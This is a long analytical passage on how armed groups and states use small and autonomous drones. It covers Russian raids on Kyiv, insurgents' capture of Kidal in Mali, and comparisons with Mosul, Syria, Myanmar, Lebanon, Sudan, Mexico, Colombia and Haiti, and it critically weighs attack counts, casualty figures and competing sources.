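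By December, autonomous guidance had moved from small test drones to large raids. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* (2026) reported that Russia launched 35 jet-powered drones in a daytime attack on 2 December and that ten people died in Kyiv. Zelenskyy's adviser Serhii Beskrestnov says in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* that Kyiv's two electronic warfare zones block drones steered by GPS or radio, but not autonomous ones. He says in NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) that the jamming forces the drones to choose targets with their onboard systems.

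A drone's program determines what it does next. Beskrestnov says the standard program has the drone keep searching for a target as long as it has fuel, while another has it strike anywhere. His explanation appears in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report. Stanovych (2026), in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*, adds that jamming can't bring such drones down and that all the missiles that can are imported. Much of the reporting on how these drones choose targets comes from Beskrestnov, so it needs confirmation from wreckage like that in Zaporizhzhia.

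If he is right, the autonomous drones over Kyiv keep attacking after they lose their signals but may no longer hit the targets their planners chose. That is good enough for an attacker who wants to frighten a city. It would be much less useful to a guerrilla force that wants to destroy one particular radar, or that depends on the goodwill of the people living around it.

Russia may also be using the raids to improve its software. The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin counted 60 to 65 jet-powered drones over Kyiv in daylight within 48 hours. Kryzhanivska reports that he argues Russia is calibrating its camera guidance and using residents' videos to see where the drones hit. She notes that the drones work better at night, so the daytime attacks need some explanation. Intimidation could also explain them, and Luzghin thinks Russia has both aims. Few armed groups could afford to use up dozens of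 jet-powered drones on testing.

### What armed groups have used

There is no well-documented case of an armed group using a true swarm, or a drone that chose its own target, in combat. These groups are known to fly piloted drones, sometimes several at once, and some, such as the Houthis, also send one-way attack drones along preset routes to fixed coordinates. The 2018 attack on Russian bases in Syria was no more advanced than this.

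The best-studied recent transfer of skills from Ukraine concerns piloting. Kempkey and colleagues cite reports that people linked to Latin American cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly FPV drones, a claim that Ukrainian counterintelligence was investigating. They conclude that "human skill, not AI knowledge" has spread so far. If the reports are true, the cartels presumably still need pilots.

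Armed groups may also have less use for autonomy than armies do. An army that flies thousands of drones a day along a long front can run short of pilots, and its enemy has jammers everywhere. A group that flies ten drones at an outpost and then disappears needs only a few pilots. If the outpost has a jammer, the group can get around it with fibre-optic drones, which don't need machine vision. Autonomy mostly removes limits that large forces face, so its first effect could be to widen the gap between states and armed groups. Guerrillas would gain more where governments jam heavily, or where they hunt down pilots, since an autonomous drone doesn't need a pilot nearby.

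The lack of known cases is weaker evidence against the use of terminal guidance than against the use of swarms. A coordinated swarm would be hard to miss, but a drone that tracks its target for the last 200 metres looks like one with a good pilot. People know about the Zaporizhzhia drones because the city had forensic investigators, officers listening for radio signals, and foreign reporters. An army outpost in the Sahel usually has none of these, so if an insurgent drone with a tracking module hit one, the soldiers would probably report it as an ordinary drone attack.

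## Mali: insurgents with small drones against an army and its Russian allies

In April 2026 two armed groups that fly small drones captured the town of Kidal, in the Malian desert, from the army and its Russian allies. Insurgents in Mali had carried out their first recorded drone attack less than three years earlier, and its bombs had failed to explode. Kidal's capture is one of the strongest cases for the view that drones empower insurgents, so how much the drones contributed to the victory deserves scrutiny.

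### The sides

Soldiers seized power in Mali in coups in 2020 and 2021. French troops and UN peacekeepers had supported the country for years, but the new rulers turned to Russia, which sent the Wagner mercenary group. Africa Corps, a paramilitary force under Russia's defence ministry, had replaced Wagner by 2025. It has about 2,500 men in Mali, according to *Russia's Africa Corps deploys new drone in Mali as strikes increase* (Lewis, 2026), a Reuters report. That is about one for every 500 square kilometres, in a country more than twice the size of France.

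The Azawad Liberation Front (FLA) is a Tuareg-led movement that wants independence for northern Mali. Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM) is al-Qaeda's affiliate in the region and also fights in Burkina Faso and Niger. The two groups have different aims but are tactically allied against the government. The regional branches of Islamic State fight separately.

### From a failed bombing to the capture of Kidal

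Insurgents in Mali used drones for scouting before they used them to attack. In August 2022, Islamic State's Sahel branch used drones to guide a ground assault on an army base, Lawfare reports. In September 2023, a JNIM quadcopter dropped two home-made bombs on a rival militia in central Mali, but neither exploded. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones*, a Reuters report (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), attributes this account to ACLED, a conflict monitoring group. A US Africa Command magazine article, reposted in *Drone Terror Rising* (Solano, 2026), describes JNIM's first attack of 2023 as a one-way drone strike, but ACLED's account is more detailed and less favourable to the group.

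In November 2023 the army and Wagner took Kidal from the separatists. The following July, the separatists and jihadists inflicted heavy casualties on Wagner at Tinzaouaten, near the Algerian border, according to ISS Africa's *Is Russia’s war against Ukraine spilling over into Africa?* The FLA's spokesman, Mohamed Elmaouloud Ramadane, told Reuters that its drone team first used one-way attack drones in that battle. Nobody has published a figure for how many people the drones killed there.

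*AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026), a study for a Moroccan think tank, dates the FLA's first FPV attack with an anti-tank warhead to June 2025, against an Africa Corps convoy. That autumn the FLA attacked buildings at Tessalit and Kidal from which the army controlled its Bayraktar TB2s. A ground station is easier for an FPV pilot to hit than a large drone in flight because it doesn't move. Pro-government sources dispute how much damage the Tessalit attack did.

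On 11 March 2026 the FLA launched about 25 drones in two waves at a military camp by Gao airport. Eighteen pilots flew the drones, so it was a mass attack, although news reports called it a swarm. A Russian Tor missile system reportedly shot down 12 drones. The second wave fared better against it, but satellite images from the next day show no major damage at the airport.

In the big offensive of 25 and 26 April, the FLA and JNIM attacked Kidal together, and fighters struck around Bamako, the capital, and at Sévaré, Mopti and Gao. They seized several towns and killed the defence minister, Sadio Camara, at his home. The Russians withdrew from Kidal, where the attackers captured a TB2 ground station intact but held it only temporarily.

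Russian and Malian forces have since retaken some of the lost territory, but the attacks continue. On 28 September JNIM ambushed an Africa Corps convoy near Niono, in central Mali. Drones hit the vehicles before the ground assault, and at least four Russians died.

### What the attack counts include

ACLED had recorded 235 drone attacks across four West African countries by mid-November 2026, 187 by JNIM and 48 by the separatist FLA and its predecessors. Islamic State West Africa Province, which mostly fights Nigeria's army, has carried out 15 since 2024.

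*AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (Noude, 2026) gives yearly ACLED figures for JNIM of fewer than 10 armed strikes in 2024 and about 80 in 2025. If those figures are compatible with the total of 187, JNIM made roughly 100 attacks in the first ten and a half months of 2026, or nine or ten a month, compared with about seven a month in 2025. That would mean the monthly rate is still rising, but much more slowly than it did in 2025.

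| Who counted | Whose attacks | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED, in Corey-Boulet and colleagues | JNIM | 2023 to mid-November 2026 | 187 |
| ACLED, in Corey-Boulet and colleagues | JNIM, the FLA and its predecessors | 2023 to mid-November 2026 | 235 |
| ACLED, in Corey-Boulet and colleagues | Islamic State West Africa Province | Since 2024 | 15 |
| Lyammouri and Milnes | Armed groups in seven countries | September 2023 to 3 July 2026 | 245 |
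| Policy Center for the New South, in Solano | Armed groups in the Sahel | September 2023 to June 2025 | Over 30 |

The last two counts come from the same think tank, but the later one covers a wider area that includes Nigeria and Cameroon. The wider area must account for part of the apparent increase in attacks, which is about eightfold in a year.

A count of attacks also treats very different events alike. Two bombs that failed to explode count as one attack, and presumably so do 25 drones at Gao. Scouting flights usually aren't counted, although a drone that shows attackers where the sentries are may help them more than one that drops a grenade. When fighters storm a base with a drone overhead, the whole battle can be counted as a drone attack. The magazine article that Solano reposted lists JNIM's assault on the base at Boulikessi, which killed more than 100 soldiers, among the region's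 drone attacks, but doesn't give the number killed by drones.

The sources sometimes disagree on whether a group had started attacking with drones. Lawfare reports that Islamic State's Sahel branch killed 64 soldiers with one-way drones at Eknewan, in Niger, in May 2025. Lyammouri and Milnes date the group's first confirmed use of drones to January 2026, at Niamey airport, and add that those drones may only have been scouting. Many attacks happen at remote posts where the only footage comes from the attackers, who have little reason to publish their misses.

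It is also unclear from the footage whether the drones have terminal guidance. Corey-Boulet and colleagues describe a quadcopter that "locks on" to a Russian vehicle and dives, while Lyammouri and Milnes credit the operators' skill.

### What Ukraine did

Ukraine had a motive for helping the separatists. In 2023 its military intelligence chief, Kyrylo Budanov, promised to "keep killing Russians anywhere on the face of this world". The Carnegie Endowment quotes him to explain Ukrainian operations in Africa. Accounts differ on what Ukraine did in Mali.

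Ramadane says Ukrainians trained the separatists to use drones in a 30-day course outside Mali in 2023. The FLA denies that Ukrainians took a direct part in its operations. Reuters could not establish who the trainers were or whom they worked for.

CNN reported in September 2026 that about 15 Ukrainian drone specialists were in northern Mali helping the rebels (republished by KTVZ as *Ukraine is fighting Russia anywhere it can*, 2026). Two of them told CNN that the team stays away from the front line, trains fighters and helps run operations, according to Sergey Eledinov's summary in allAfrica's *Mali* (2026). One operator said that he coordinates rebel operations remotely and that Ukrainians helped take Kidal.

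After the battle of Tinzaouaten, a spokesman for Ukrainian military intelligence said that the rebels had received all the information they needed. Mali and Niger broke off relations with Ukraine over this, though the Ukrainian foreign ministry denied involvement. On 2 November 2026, in reply to accusations from Mali and Niger, the ministry again denied that Ukraine supports armed groups in the Sahel.

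All the parties have reasons to distort their accounts. The FLA doesn't want to look like a foreign proxy, and a Ukrainian operator may exaggerate his part in a victory. Kyiv has opened eight embassies and other missions in Africa since 2023 and doesn't want to lose them. The training course is the most believable claim, because the FLA gains little by admitting to it. Specialists were probably also present in 2026, since some of them talked to a broadcaster, but the only evidence of their role at Kidal is one participant's account. "Direct involvement" is vague enough that the FLA and the operator could both be describing the same man at a screen hundreds of kilometres away.

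Ukraine's help can't explain most of the region's drone attacks. Reuters puts Tinzaouaten about ten months after the course, so the separatists finished it around September 2023, the same month JNIM dropped its two bombs. JNIM has since made about 80 per cent of the two groups' recorded attacks, and Noude notes that no source directly links JNIM to Ukrainian training. The FLA may have passed skills to its ally, but Reuters couldn't determine whether it did. Ukraine's contribution is easier to see in the quality of the FLA's attacks, which were fewer than JNIM's but more difficult.

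### Whether drones won Kidal

Corey-Boulet and colleagues write that cheap drones have deprived the region's governments of air superiority. *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* (Allen 2026), a report for the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, similarly concludes that easier access to drones has given non-state actors an advantage. For Kidal, the best evidence for this argument comes from the months before the assault, when the FLA used drones against both supply convoys and the TB2 control buildings. A desert garrison depends on convoys for supplies and on aircraft to spot attackers early. If the drone attacks left the garrison short of supplies or less able to detect an approaching force, they contributed to the town's capture. This is plausible, but confirming it would require records from inside the garrison.

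There is less evidence that drones mattered much in the assault itself. The FLA's own footage from Kidal shows four FPV attacks. Lyammouri and Milnes call this restrained for such a large offensive and suspect that the group was short of operators, equipment and reliable drones. The real number may well be higher, but fighters on the ground occupied the town.

Comparing the FLA's attacks on Gao and Kidal suggests that drones were not the main cause of the insurgents' success. In March, the FLA sent about 25 drones to Gao in the largest drone attack the insurgents had ever made, but did no visible major damage. At Kidal it apparently used far fewer, alongside a ground attack, and won. The comparison is imperfect because Gao had a Russian missile system.

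The timing of the April offensive explains much of its outcome without reference to drones. Two groups that had often fought for different things attacked several towns at once, and one of them reached the defence minister's house near the capital. The army had to defend Bamako, so it could not send its reserves to Kidal, over a thousand kilometres away by road, and the 2,500 Russians were too few to be strong everywhere. Eledinov thinks that 15 foreign specialists, however well supplied, could not change the character of the fighting, and he attributes the capture of Kidal to the FLA and JNIM.

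Tuareg rebels had also taken Kidal before, without armed drones. They captured it in 2012, drove the army out again in 2014 and kept control until November 2023. The army then held it for only two and a half years. But the rebels of 2014 didn't face Russian troops or Turkish drones, so the FLA may have needed armed drones to take the town in 2026.

Lyammouri and Milnes also ran a computer simulation of attacks on bases. Assaults that combined drones with ground troops made up 16 per cent of the attacks but caused 65 per cent of the expected casualties. The simulation partly assumes that ground troops matter most, so this result does not prove it. Lyammouri and Milnes gave a force of more than 150 fighters a 90 per cent chance of completing the attack even if the defenders stop its drone, and they acknowledge that nobody can measure that figure directly from the record.

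Their database of real attacks is also limited because all 245 incidents involved drones, so it can't show how often similar assaults succeed without them. Dedicated defences such as jammers or missiles engaged the drones in only ten cases. The insurgents therefore built their record mostly against soldiers with rifles, and armies with better defences might give them much more trouble.

The evidence suggests drones were a real help to the insurgents but not the main reason Kidal fell. Lyammouri and Milnes think the groups could do more damage with more drones, but that getting large numbers would require an industry or a state sponsor. Their view is close to the argument that cheap drones favour industrial states. The FLA seems to have found foreign instructors, but nobody has shown that it has found a foreign factory to supply it with drones.

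### The state's answer

After losing Kidal, Africa Corps turned to air power. Lewis reports an analysis by Conflict Insights Group, an American research organisation, which found that the Russians had begun using the Lancet, a one-way attack drone, with a surveillance drone from the same manufacturer. The group identified at least ten strikes by the pair since April. Other monitors have recorded Shaheds and their Russian versions in Mali.

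Recorded air and drone strikes in Mali rose from just under 7 a week in the year before the offensive to nearly 16 a week after it. Recorded deaths from them rose by nearly 150 per cent, from just under 25 a week to more than 60. Deaths per strike hardly changed, at a little under four, so the extra deaths came from more strikes, not deadlier ones. Nearly 16 strikes a week comes to more than 400 between late April and mid-November. Only ten are known to have been Lancet strikes, so the new drone probably accounts for little of the increase unless most of its strikes went unidentified.

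These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that the insurgents ended the government's air superiority. In under seven months, government and Russian forces carried out more recorded strikes in Mali alone than JNIM and the FLA had in four countries over three years. Many of the government and Russian strikes also came from aircraft or large drones that carry heavier weapons. Government bases are less safe than they were, but the government and its Russian allies still do most of the bombing.

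Some territory is back under government control, but the sources don't establish that air strikes were the reason, and the same caution applies to Kidal. Kurtz and colleagues found that earlier drone strikes had not stopped Mali's jihadists from expanding. Noude reports that Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger have bought Turkish armed drones and also announced a joint force of 5,000 men, which suggests that they don't expect to hold ground from the air.

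The insurgents could also win by persuading the Russians to leave, which would fit Mack's theory of unequal stakes. More than 200 Russian fighters died in Mali between July 2024 and August 2026, according to ACLED figures cited by allAfrica. That is a lot for a force of 2,500, even allowing for replacements. But Moscow has accepted far greater losses in Ukraine, and so far it has answered the defeat at Kidal with more strikes. Moscow probably values its reputation as a protector of friendly governments more than the lives of its fighters. Ukraine's involvement also lets Moscow blame a setback on Kyiv instead of on its own troops.

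Mali's government can't leave as its Russian allies can, so it will have to deal with the consequences of civilian deaths for longer. Its state television presents drone strikes as precise attacks on terrorists. *A Recurring Pattern* (Vandermeersch, 2026), an investigation by Bellingcat and the magazine Jeune Afrique, found evidence against this, including strikes on vehicles and commercial activity in the north that reportedly killed civilians. Conflict Insights Group says that a Lancet almost certainly hit a vehicle carrying civilians at least once, and expects such deaths to bring the jihadists more recruits. Recruitment in the desert is very hard to measure, but this forecast fits Rigterink's evidence from Pakistan that drone strikes can backfire.

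## Small drones in other irregular wars

Drones helped insurgents take Kidal, but a ground assault and an overstretched army mattered more. To find out whether Mali is typical, we can ask the same four questions about other wars: what the drones were used for, how many attacks and casualties observers recorded, how the other side responded, and whether territory changed hands.

### Islamic State in Mosul

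Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed Lebanese movement, flew a drone over northern Israel in 2004 and loaded another with explosives in 2006. Islamic State later became the first armed group to bomb its enemies with small drones month after month, especially around Mosul, the Iraqi city it had captured in 2014.

The Islamic State's drones first killed people in October 2016, when a bomb hidden inside one exploded as two Kurdish soldiers examined it, according to *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018). By January 2017 the group was dropping grenades from modified quadcopters. At its peak that spring, it carried out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month across Iraq and Syria. It also used drones to guide suicide drivers through the streets by radio, correct mortar fire and film propaganda. General Raymond Thomas, who then led American special operations forces, described 70 drones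 appearing within 24 hours, with as many as 12 overhead at once. The Iraqis could only shoot at them with small arms, and Thomas said the Iraqi advance nearly stopped.

Military officials believed the drones killed somewhat more than a dozen people. Even if all those deaths came in the three spring months, that is fewer than one for every ten attacks. The number of wounded is much less certain. Rassler writes of dozens, but he also quotes a Mosul surgeon who said in February 2017 that his hospital was receiving at least ten drone victims a day. At that rate, a single hospital would have treated dozens within a week, so either the surgeon was describing an unusually bad period or the usual estimate leaves out many civilians.

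By June 2017 the number of drones over Mosul had fallen to one or two a day, down from 10 to 15, and most were scouting. An American military spokesman gave these figures in a news report copied by the blog intuitivefred888 (2017). The report credited counter-drone equipment that the American-led coalition had rushed to the city. Islamic State had also lost most of Mosul by then, which left it fewer places to launch from. It still had drones in Syria, where that same month a soldier near Raqqa told French journalists that drones bombed his side about 15 times a day.

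*Defeat by Annihilation*, a study of the battle, reports that the fight for east Mosul lasted 97 days and ended on 24 January 2017. So the group lost half the city before its drone campaign peaked, and the rest by July. Drones held up the Iraqi army on some days, but the army had American air support and far more troops, and it kept advancing.

### Hayat Tahrir al-Sham in Syria

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist group that governed part of north-western Syria, attacked the army of President Bashar al-Assad on 27 November 2024. It took Aleppo within days and Damascus on 8 December. Its fighters supported the ground offensive with FPV and bomb-dropping drones, which they used mainly against army positions and vehicles.

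Two days after Damascus fell, the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that Ukrainian military intelligence had sent HTS about 20 drone operators and 150 FPV drones a few weeks before the offensive. Western intelligence sources told him that this aid had played only a modest part in the victory. That is easy to believe, since Ukraine itself was using about 150 drones every half hour in 2025.

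HTS also had its own drones, so drones could have played a large role even if Ukraine's was modest. In a conversation with Jon Bateman, Steve Feldstein names HTS among the groups that have used small drones and says such groups can now build quadcopters in a garage with 3D printers (Bateman and Feldstein). Drones may have helped HTS break through around Aleppo, where the army was still resisting.

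After that, much of the army stopped fighting and abandoned one city after another. Its soldiers were badly paid and demoralised, Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Israel had just weakened Hezbollah, which had fought for Assad for years. The army would probably have lost even to an offensive without drones. The government also had no time to adapt. If the front had held for a year, Assad's allies could have sent jammers and more drones, and the war might have looked more like the one in Myanmar.

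### Myanmar

After Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, many of its opponents took up arms. Some joined new militias, while others fought alongside ethnic armies that had controlled parts of the borderlands for decades. In *How Myanmar’s War Became the World’s Second Biggest Drone Fight*, Arnold ranks the war second only to Ukraine's in the intensity of its drone attacks.

Myanmar's rebels adopted small drones before the military did. In *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025), Richard Horsey of the International Crisis Group says they adapted commercial multirotor drones and built simple fixed-wing ones in workshops, using them to scout and to bomb fortified bases and supply lines. He calls drones a key element in the resistance's unprecedented battlefield successes. Rebels also allegedly brought down an Mi-17 transport helicopter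 with an FPV drone, according to CSIS's *Illicit Innovation*.

These successes included the capture of Lashio in August 2024, when an ethnic army took the north-eastern city and the regional command headquartered there. Myanmar is therefore better evidence than Mali for the view that small drones help insurgents against their own government. The rebels were fighting a national army, which couldn't go home as a foreign force could, and many of them had started with no military training and no state supplying them with drones.

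By October 2025, Horsey wrote, the army had spent a year integrating drones into its operations and deploying countermeasures, with Chinese and Russian support. This had reduced the rebels' advantage but not eliminated it. Both sides were by then using or developing FPV drones, fibre-optic cables and thermal cameras, and neither could dominate.

The army also recovered because it had begun conscripting civilians in 2024, which gave it more infantry. It regained Lashio without a battle in April 2025, when the rebels handed the town back after pressure from China. Arnold thinks drones shaped the war in ways that would have been unimaginable in the previous seven decades of fighting, but did not determine its course on their own. That seems right, since drones made it easier to take bases, but the army got some ground back because China preferred it to the rebels.

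### Hezbollah and Hamas against Israel

Hezbollah has used small drones against Israel, a much harder opponent than the armies of Mali or Myanmar. RFE/RL reported that in 2026 the group's fibre-optic drones, which Israel's jammers can't stop, killed three Israeli soldiers and one Israeli civilian within a month.

Arab Center Washington DC reports that anonymous Israeli officials complained that the military leadership had done little about their 2024 warning that Hezbollah would use such drones. It also reports that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced a special team of experts on 3 May 2026. Hezbollah publishes videos of its attacks, and its spokesman says Israeli soldiers now live in fear of them. Like the insurgents' footage from Mali, the videos probably leave out attacks that missed.

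Losing three soldiers a month makes no difference to the balance of forces, but it could matter politically. Before Israel left southern Lebanon in 2000, it was losing roughly 20 soldiers a year in combat there, and those losses turned many Israelis against staying. Three a month would be a higher rate if it lasted. But Mack's theory is about unequal stakes, and since Hamas attacked from Gaza on 7 October 2023, Israelis have probably been more willing to accept losses to keep enemies away from their border. Neither RFE/RL nor the Arab Center credits Hezbollah's drones with changing who holds any part of Lebanon.

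At the start of its ground assault on Israel in October 2023, Hamas used a few small commercial drones to drop explosives on observation towers, cameras and communications equipment along the border. This left Israeli commanders partly blind while Hamas fighters broke through. The drones worked so well because Israel wasn't expecting them, so Hamas could hardly have repeated the attack a week later.

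### Sudan

Sudan's civil war began in April 2023 as a fight between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary organisation. Both sides have foreign drones. The army has received them from countries including Turkey and Iran. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly supplied the RSF, but denies doing so.

Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, said his office had registered more than 1,000 civilians killed by drone strikes in Sudan between January and May 2026, or nearly seven a day (Magdy, 2026, *Drone strikes killed over 1,000 civilians in Sudan in 5 months*). This is the largest civilian toll in any of these wars, but the figure does not distinguish between small and large drones.

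The best-documented drone attacks in Sudan involved large drones. Feldstein says many people credit military drones with helping the army retake Khartoum, the capital, in 2025. He also says Chinese Wing Loong II drones helped the RSF capture El Fasher later that year. The Arab Center describes the RSF launching other large Chinese models from an airbase in South Darfur and hitting bomb shelters, mosques and community centres. The RSF has also struck Port Sudan, which is more than 1,000 kilometres from any territory it holds and beyond the range of any quadcopter. Small drones must have caused some of the deaths, but the war in Sudan mainly shows what large drones can do when foreign states supply both sides.

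Both sides in Sudan's war have killed civilians with drones. Army strikes on 15 and 16 February 2026 reportedly killed at least 57, including 15 children. In June, RSF strikes on El Obeid, an army supply centre, killed more than 60. NDTV's *Over 1,000 Civilians Died In Sudan Drone Strikes* gives an 81 per cent rise in drone attacks in 2025 and a 600 per cent rise in deaths. If both figures are right, the average attack killed nearly four times as many people as the year before, but they come from an automatic summary above the article and need checking.

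Neither side can do much to stop the strikes. The army has intercepted about 13 per cent of the drones it engaged or faced, and the RSF only 2.3 per cent. Drones helped each side take a major city but didn't help either win the war. Troops still had to enter Khartoum street by street, and the RSF besieged El Fasher for well over a year before it fell.

### Mexican cartels

Mexican cartels fight for profit, not to replace the government or drive out an occupier, so they can succeed without winning a war in the usual sense. A cartel benefits if its rivals leave a valley, the police stop patrolling it, and residents pay up or move away.

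Cartels use drones for attacks, smuggling and watching the police. Mexico's defence ministry counted 5 drone attacks in 2020 and 260 in the first half of 2023. ABC News' *Mexican army acknowledges some of its soldiers have been killed* (2024) instead gives "at least 260" for all of 2023 and warns that this may be too low, since people in parts of Michoacán state describe drone bombings as almost daily.

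Later figures should not be added to this series because they come from different counts. *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels, 2021-2025* (Doctor, Cubukcu and colleagues, 2026) used public information and found 221 incidents in five years, whereas the ministry had counted 600 in the first two and a half of those years. Latin Times' *Trump Administration Weighs Drone Strikes on Mexican Cartels* reports another count, of 35 attacks in 2023 and 77 in 2024. Depending on the source, 2023 had either 35 attacks or at least 260. Comparing the ministry's figure for 2023 with the Latin Times figure for 2024 would suggest that attacks fell sharply, although the count in Latin Times more than doubled between those two years.

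Part of the problem is deciding what counts as one attack. In November 2026 attackers dropped at least seven explosives from drones on security forces in a village in Chihuahua state. The headline of Estrada (2026), *Atacan con siete drones explosivos a fuerzas de seguridad*, refers to seven explosive drones, but the state's security ministry reported seven explosives. The incident could be counted as one attack or seven. One cartel, La Nueva Familia Michoacana, had 20 incidents in 2024, 15 of them within 72 hours, and two in 2025, according to the summary of Doctor and colleagues' findings in Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels* (2026).

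The death figures are more useful. Only 27 of the 221 incidents killed anyone, and 77 people died in total. Mexico had well over 100,000 homicides in those five years, so drones caused a tiny share of them. In 2024 the defence minister admitted for the first time that cartel drones had killed some of his soldiers, but said the army still faced far more roadside bombs. A single explosive device killed eight soldiers in Michoacán in 2025, according to ABC News' *Why Mexican cartels are increasingly using car bombs and other explosives* (2026).

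Cartels most often attack civilians, village defence forces and rivals. Attacks on the army and police are rarer but seem to be increasing. Cartels usually drop explosives from quadcopters, but Doctor and colleagues found that the Jalisco cartel had also adopted FPV drones that explode on contact. CSIS describes a failed FPV attack by the cartel in April 2025. Amaya's *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America* cites experts who said criminals in the region had not yet used drones that crash into their targets, but that is out of date.

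Mexico's defence minister says the army has deployed 165 counter-drone systems along the northern border with good results. However, drone attacks have been concentrated far to the south, in Michoacán and Guerrero. They have also been spreading, and Zarate (2026), in *Cárteles mexicanos usan drones para lanzar explosivos y transportar drogas*, reports them in 17 states.

### Armed groups in Colombia

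Colombia's armed groups include the National Liberation Army (ELN), a guerrilla movement, and factions that rejected the 2016 peace agreement between the government and the larger FARC guerrillas. Most have political origins, but they also live off cocaine and illegal mining. The UN Mine Action Service concludes in *Uncrewed aircraft systems with explosive payloads* (2026) that the groups seem to use drones to control the corridors through which they move drugs and gold, rather than to defeat the army.

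Drone attacks in Colombia began rising later than in Mexico, but then rose faster. The defence ministry recorded none in 2023, 61 in 2024 and 333 in 2025. ACLED counted 1, 38 and 149 in the same years, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). UNMAS suggests that one reason for the timing is the March 2024 breakdown of a ceasefire between the government and one of the armed groups. Some of the increase may therefore reflect more fighting in general, not only a switch to drones.

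Armed groups in Colombia carried out 121 drone attacks in the first five months of 2026, killing 21 people and wounding 145, according to the United Nations' *Attacks with Uncrewed Aircraft Systems (UAS) Carrying Explosive Devices in Colombia* (2026). Monthly attacks rose from 13 in January to 32 in May. The attacks targeted the army 46 times and the police 26 times, while 14 hit homes and three hit schools. Civilians made up 32 per cent of the people affected.

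UNMAS also links drones to a rise in military casualties from 464 in 2023 to 938 in 2025. Drones cannot have caused all the 2023 casualties, because the ministry recorded no drone attacks that year and ACLED recorded only one. The figures probably include casualties from other weapons.

The UN counted two attacks in those five months by "swarms", meaning connected drones under a single command centre. One involved at least 15 drones and wounded two soldiers, whereas a single explosive dropped on a house in the village of La Jagua killed three people. Like the larger attack on Gao in Mali, that swarm attack suggests that armed groups can launch many drones at once before they learn to do much damage with them.

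In response, the army set up a drone battalion of nearly 250 people in October 2025 and is buying jammers. The government has invited bids for an "Anti-Drone Shield", estimated to cost $1.69 billion, and has arranged to borrow three large Reaper drones from the United States to watch trafficking routes. So far, attacks have continued to increase and spread. ACLED recorded them in 12 municipalities in 2024 and 41 in 2025.

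### Civilians and the governments that bomb gangs

Small drones frighten far more people than they kill. A Mosul resident told a reporter in 2017 that nobody could leave the house without checking the sky. In 2023, some 600 people reportedly fled Nuevo Caracol, in Guerrero, during constant drone attacks. In Colombia, drones were probably one reason more than 54,000 people fled the Catatumbo region in 2025, although the ELN was also waging a major ground offensive there. UNMAS points out that civilians can't tell whether a drone overhead is armed or used only for surveillance, so even an unarmed one can drive people off the street.

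This fear is useful in itself to a cartel, but it partly harms insurgents who need food, recruits and information from the people around them. Some insurgents seem to recognise this. In June 2025 a FARC faction handed out notices telling people in two Colombian regions to stay away from the bases and police stations it planned to bomb. Such warnings don't help much where the police station is on the main square, because residents can't easily avoid it.

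Governments' drones can be far deadlier. Haiti's security forces began using explosive drones against the gangs of Port-au-Prince in March 2025. By 21 January 2026, the drones had killed at least 1,243 people in 141 operations, according to Human Rights Watch figures that Amaya cites. At least 43 of the dead were adults who reportedly didn't belong to a gang, and 17 were children. The operations killed almost nine people each on average, compared with about one death for every three attacks in the Mexican incidents and one for every six in the Colombian ones. An operation in Haiti may involve several drones, which would explain some of the gap. The gangs could also respond with drones of their own. CSIS reports that they have already used drones against a Kenyan-led security mission and probably have several in storage, and that one gang leader has threatened to kill people with them.

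Of these cases, Haiti comes closest to a conflict in which only the government uses small drones heavily. Amaya's report, from September 2026, still describes years of attempts to contain the gangs without much success. If cheap drones favoured states as strongly as some analysts expect, the police should have been able to retake gang-held neighbourhoods. However, Haiti's police are few and badly equipped, so the case only tests drones used without enough officers to follow up on the strikes. Paddy Ginn, an expert on organised crime, warns that gangs can respond by hiding more deeply among civilians, which would make each strike harder to justify.

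### Comparing the cases

| Who used drones | Main use | Recorded scale | Response | Territory or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State, 2016–17 | Bombing, scouting, guiding suicide drivers | 60 to over 100 attacks a month at the peak; over a dozen killed | Counter-drone equipment | Lost Mosul |
| HTS, 2024 | Supporting a ground offensive | About 150 Ukrainian FPV drones, plus its own | Army collapsed before it could adapt | Won the war in 12 days |
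| Myanmar's rebels, since 2021 | Bombing bases and supply lines | Part of the second most intense drone war | Army's own drones and countermeasures, with Chinese and Russian help | Took bases and towns, then lost some |
| Hezbollah, 2026 | FPV attacks on soldiers | Three soldiers and one civilian killed in a month | Team of experts | No change credited to drones |
| Both sides in Sudan | Strikes on cities and troops, many by large drones | Over 1,000 civilians killed in five months | Few interceptions | Each side took a major city |
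| Mexican cartels | Bombing rivals and villages, smuggling | 221 incidents and 77 killed, 2021–25 | Counter-drone systems, many on the border | Some villages emptied |
| Colombian groups | Bombing soldiers and police | 121 attacks and 21 killed, January to May 2026 | Jammers, drone battalion | Pressure on trafficking routes |

Groups that made more drone attacks did not reliably gain more ground. Islamic State lost Mosul despite constant drone bombing, and HTS had only a modest number of foreign drones when it took power in Syria. The successful groups had infantry that could advance and an opponent short of willing soldiers, as the FLA and JNIM did at Kidal. Small drones seem to help most when they support a ground force that is already close to winning and the other side has had no time to prepare. In Mosul and Myanmar, the forces facing drones needed outside help to catch up, and they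 got it within about a year or two of the drones becoming a serious problem.

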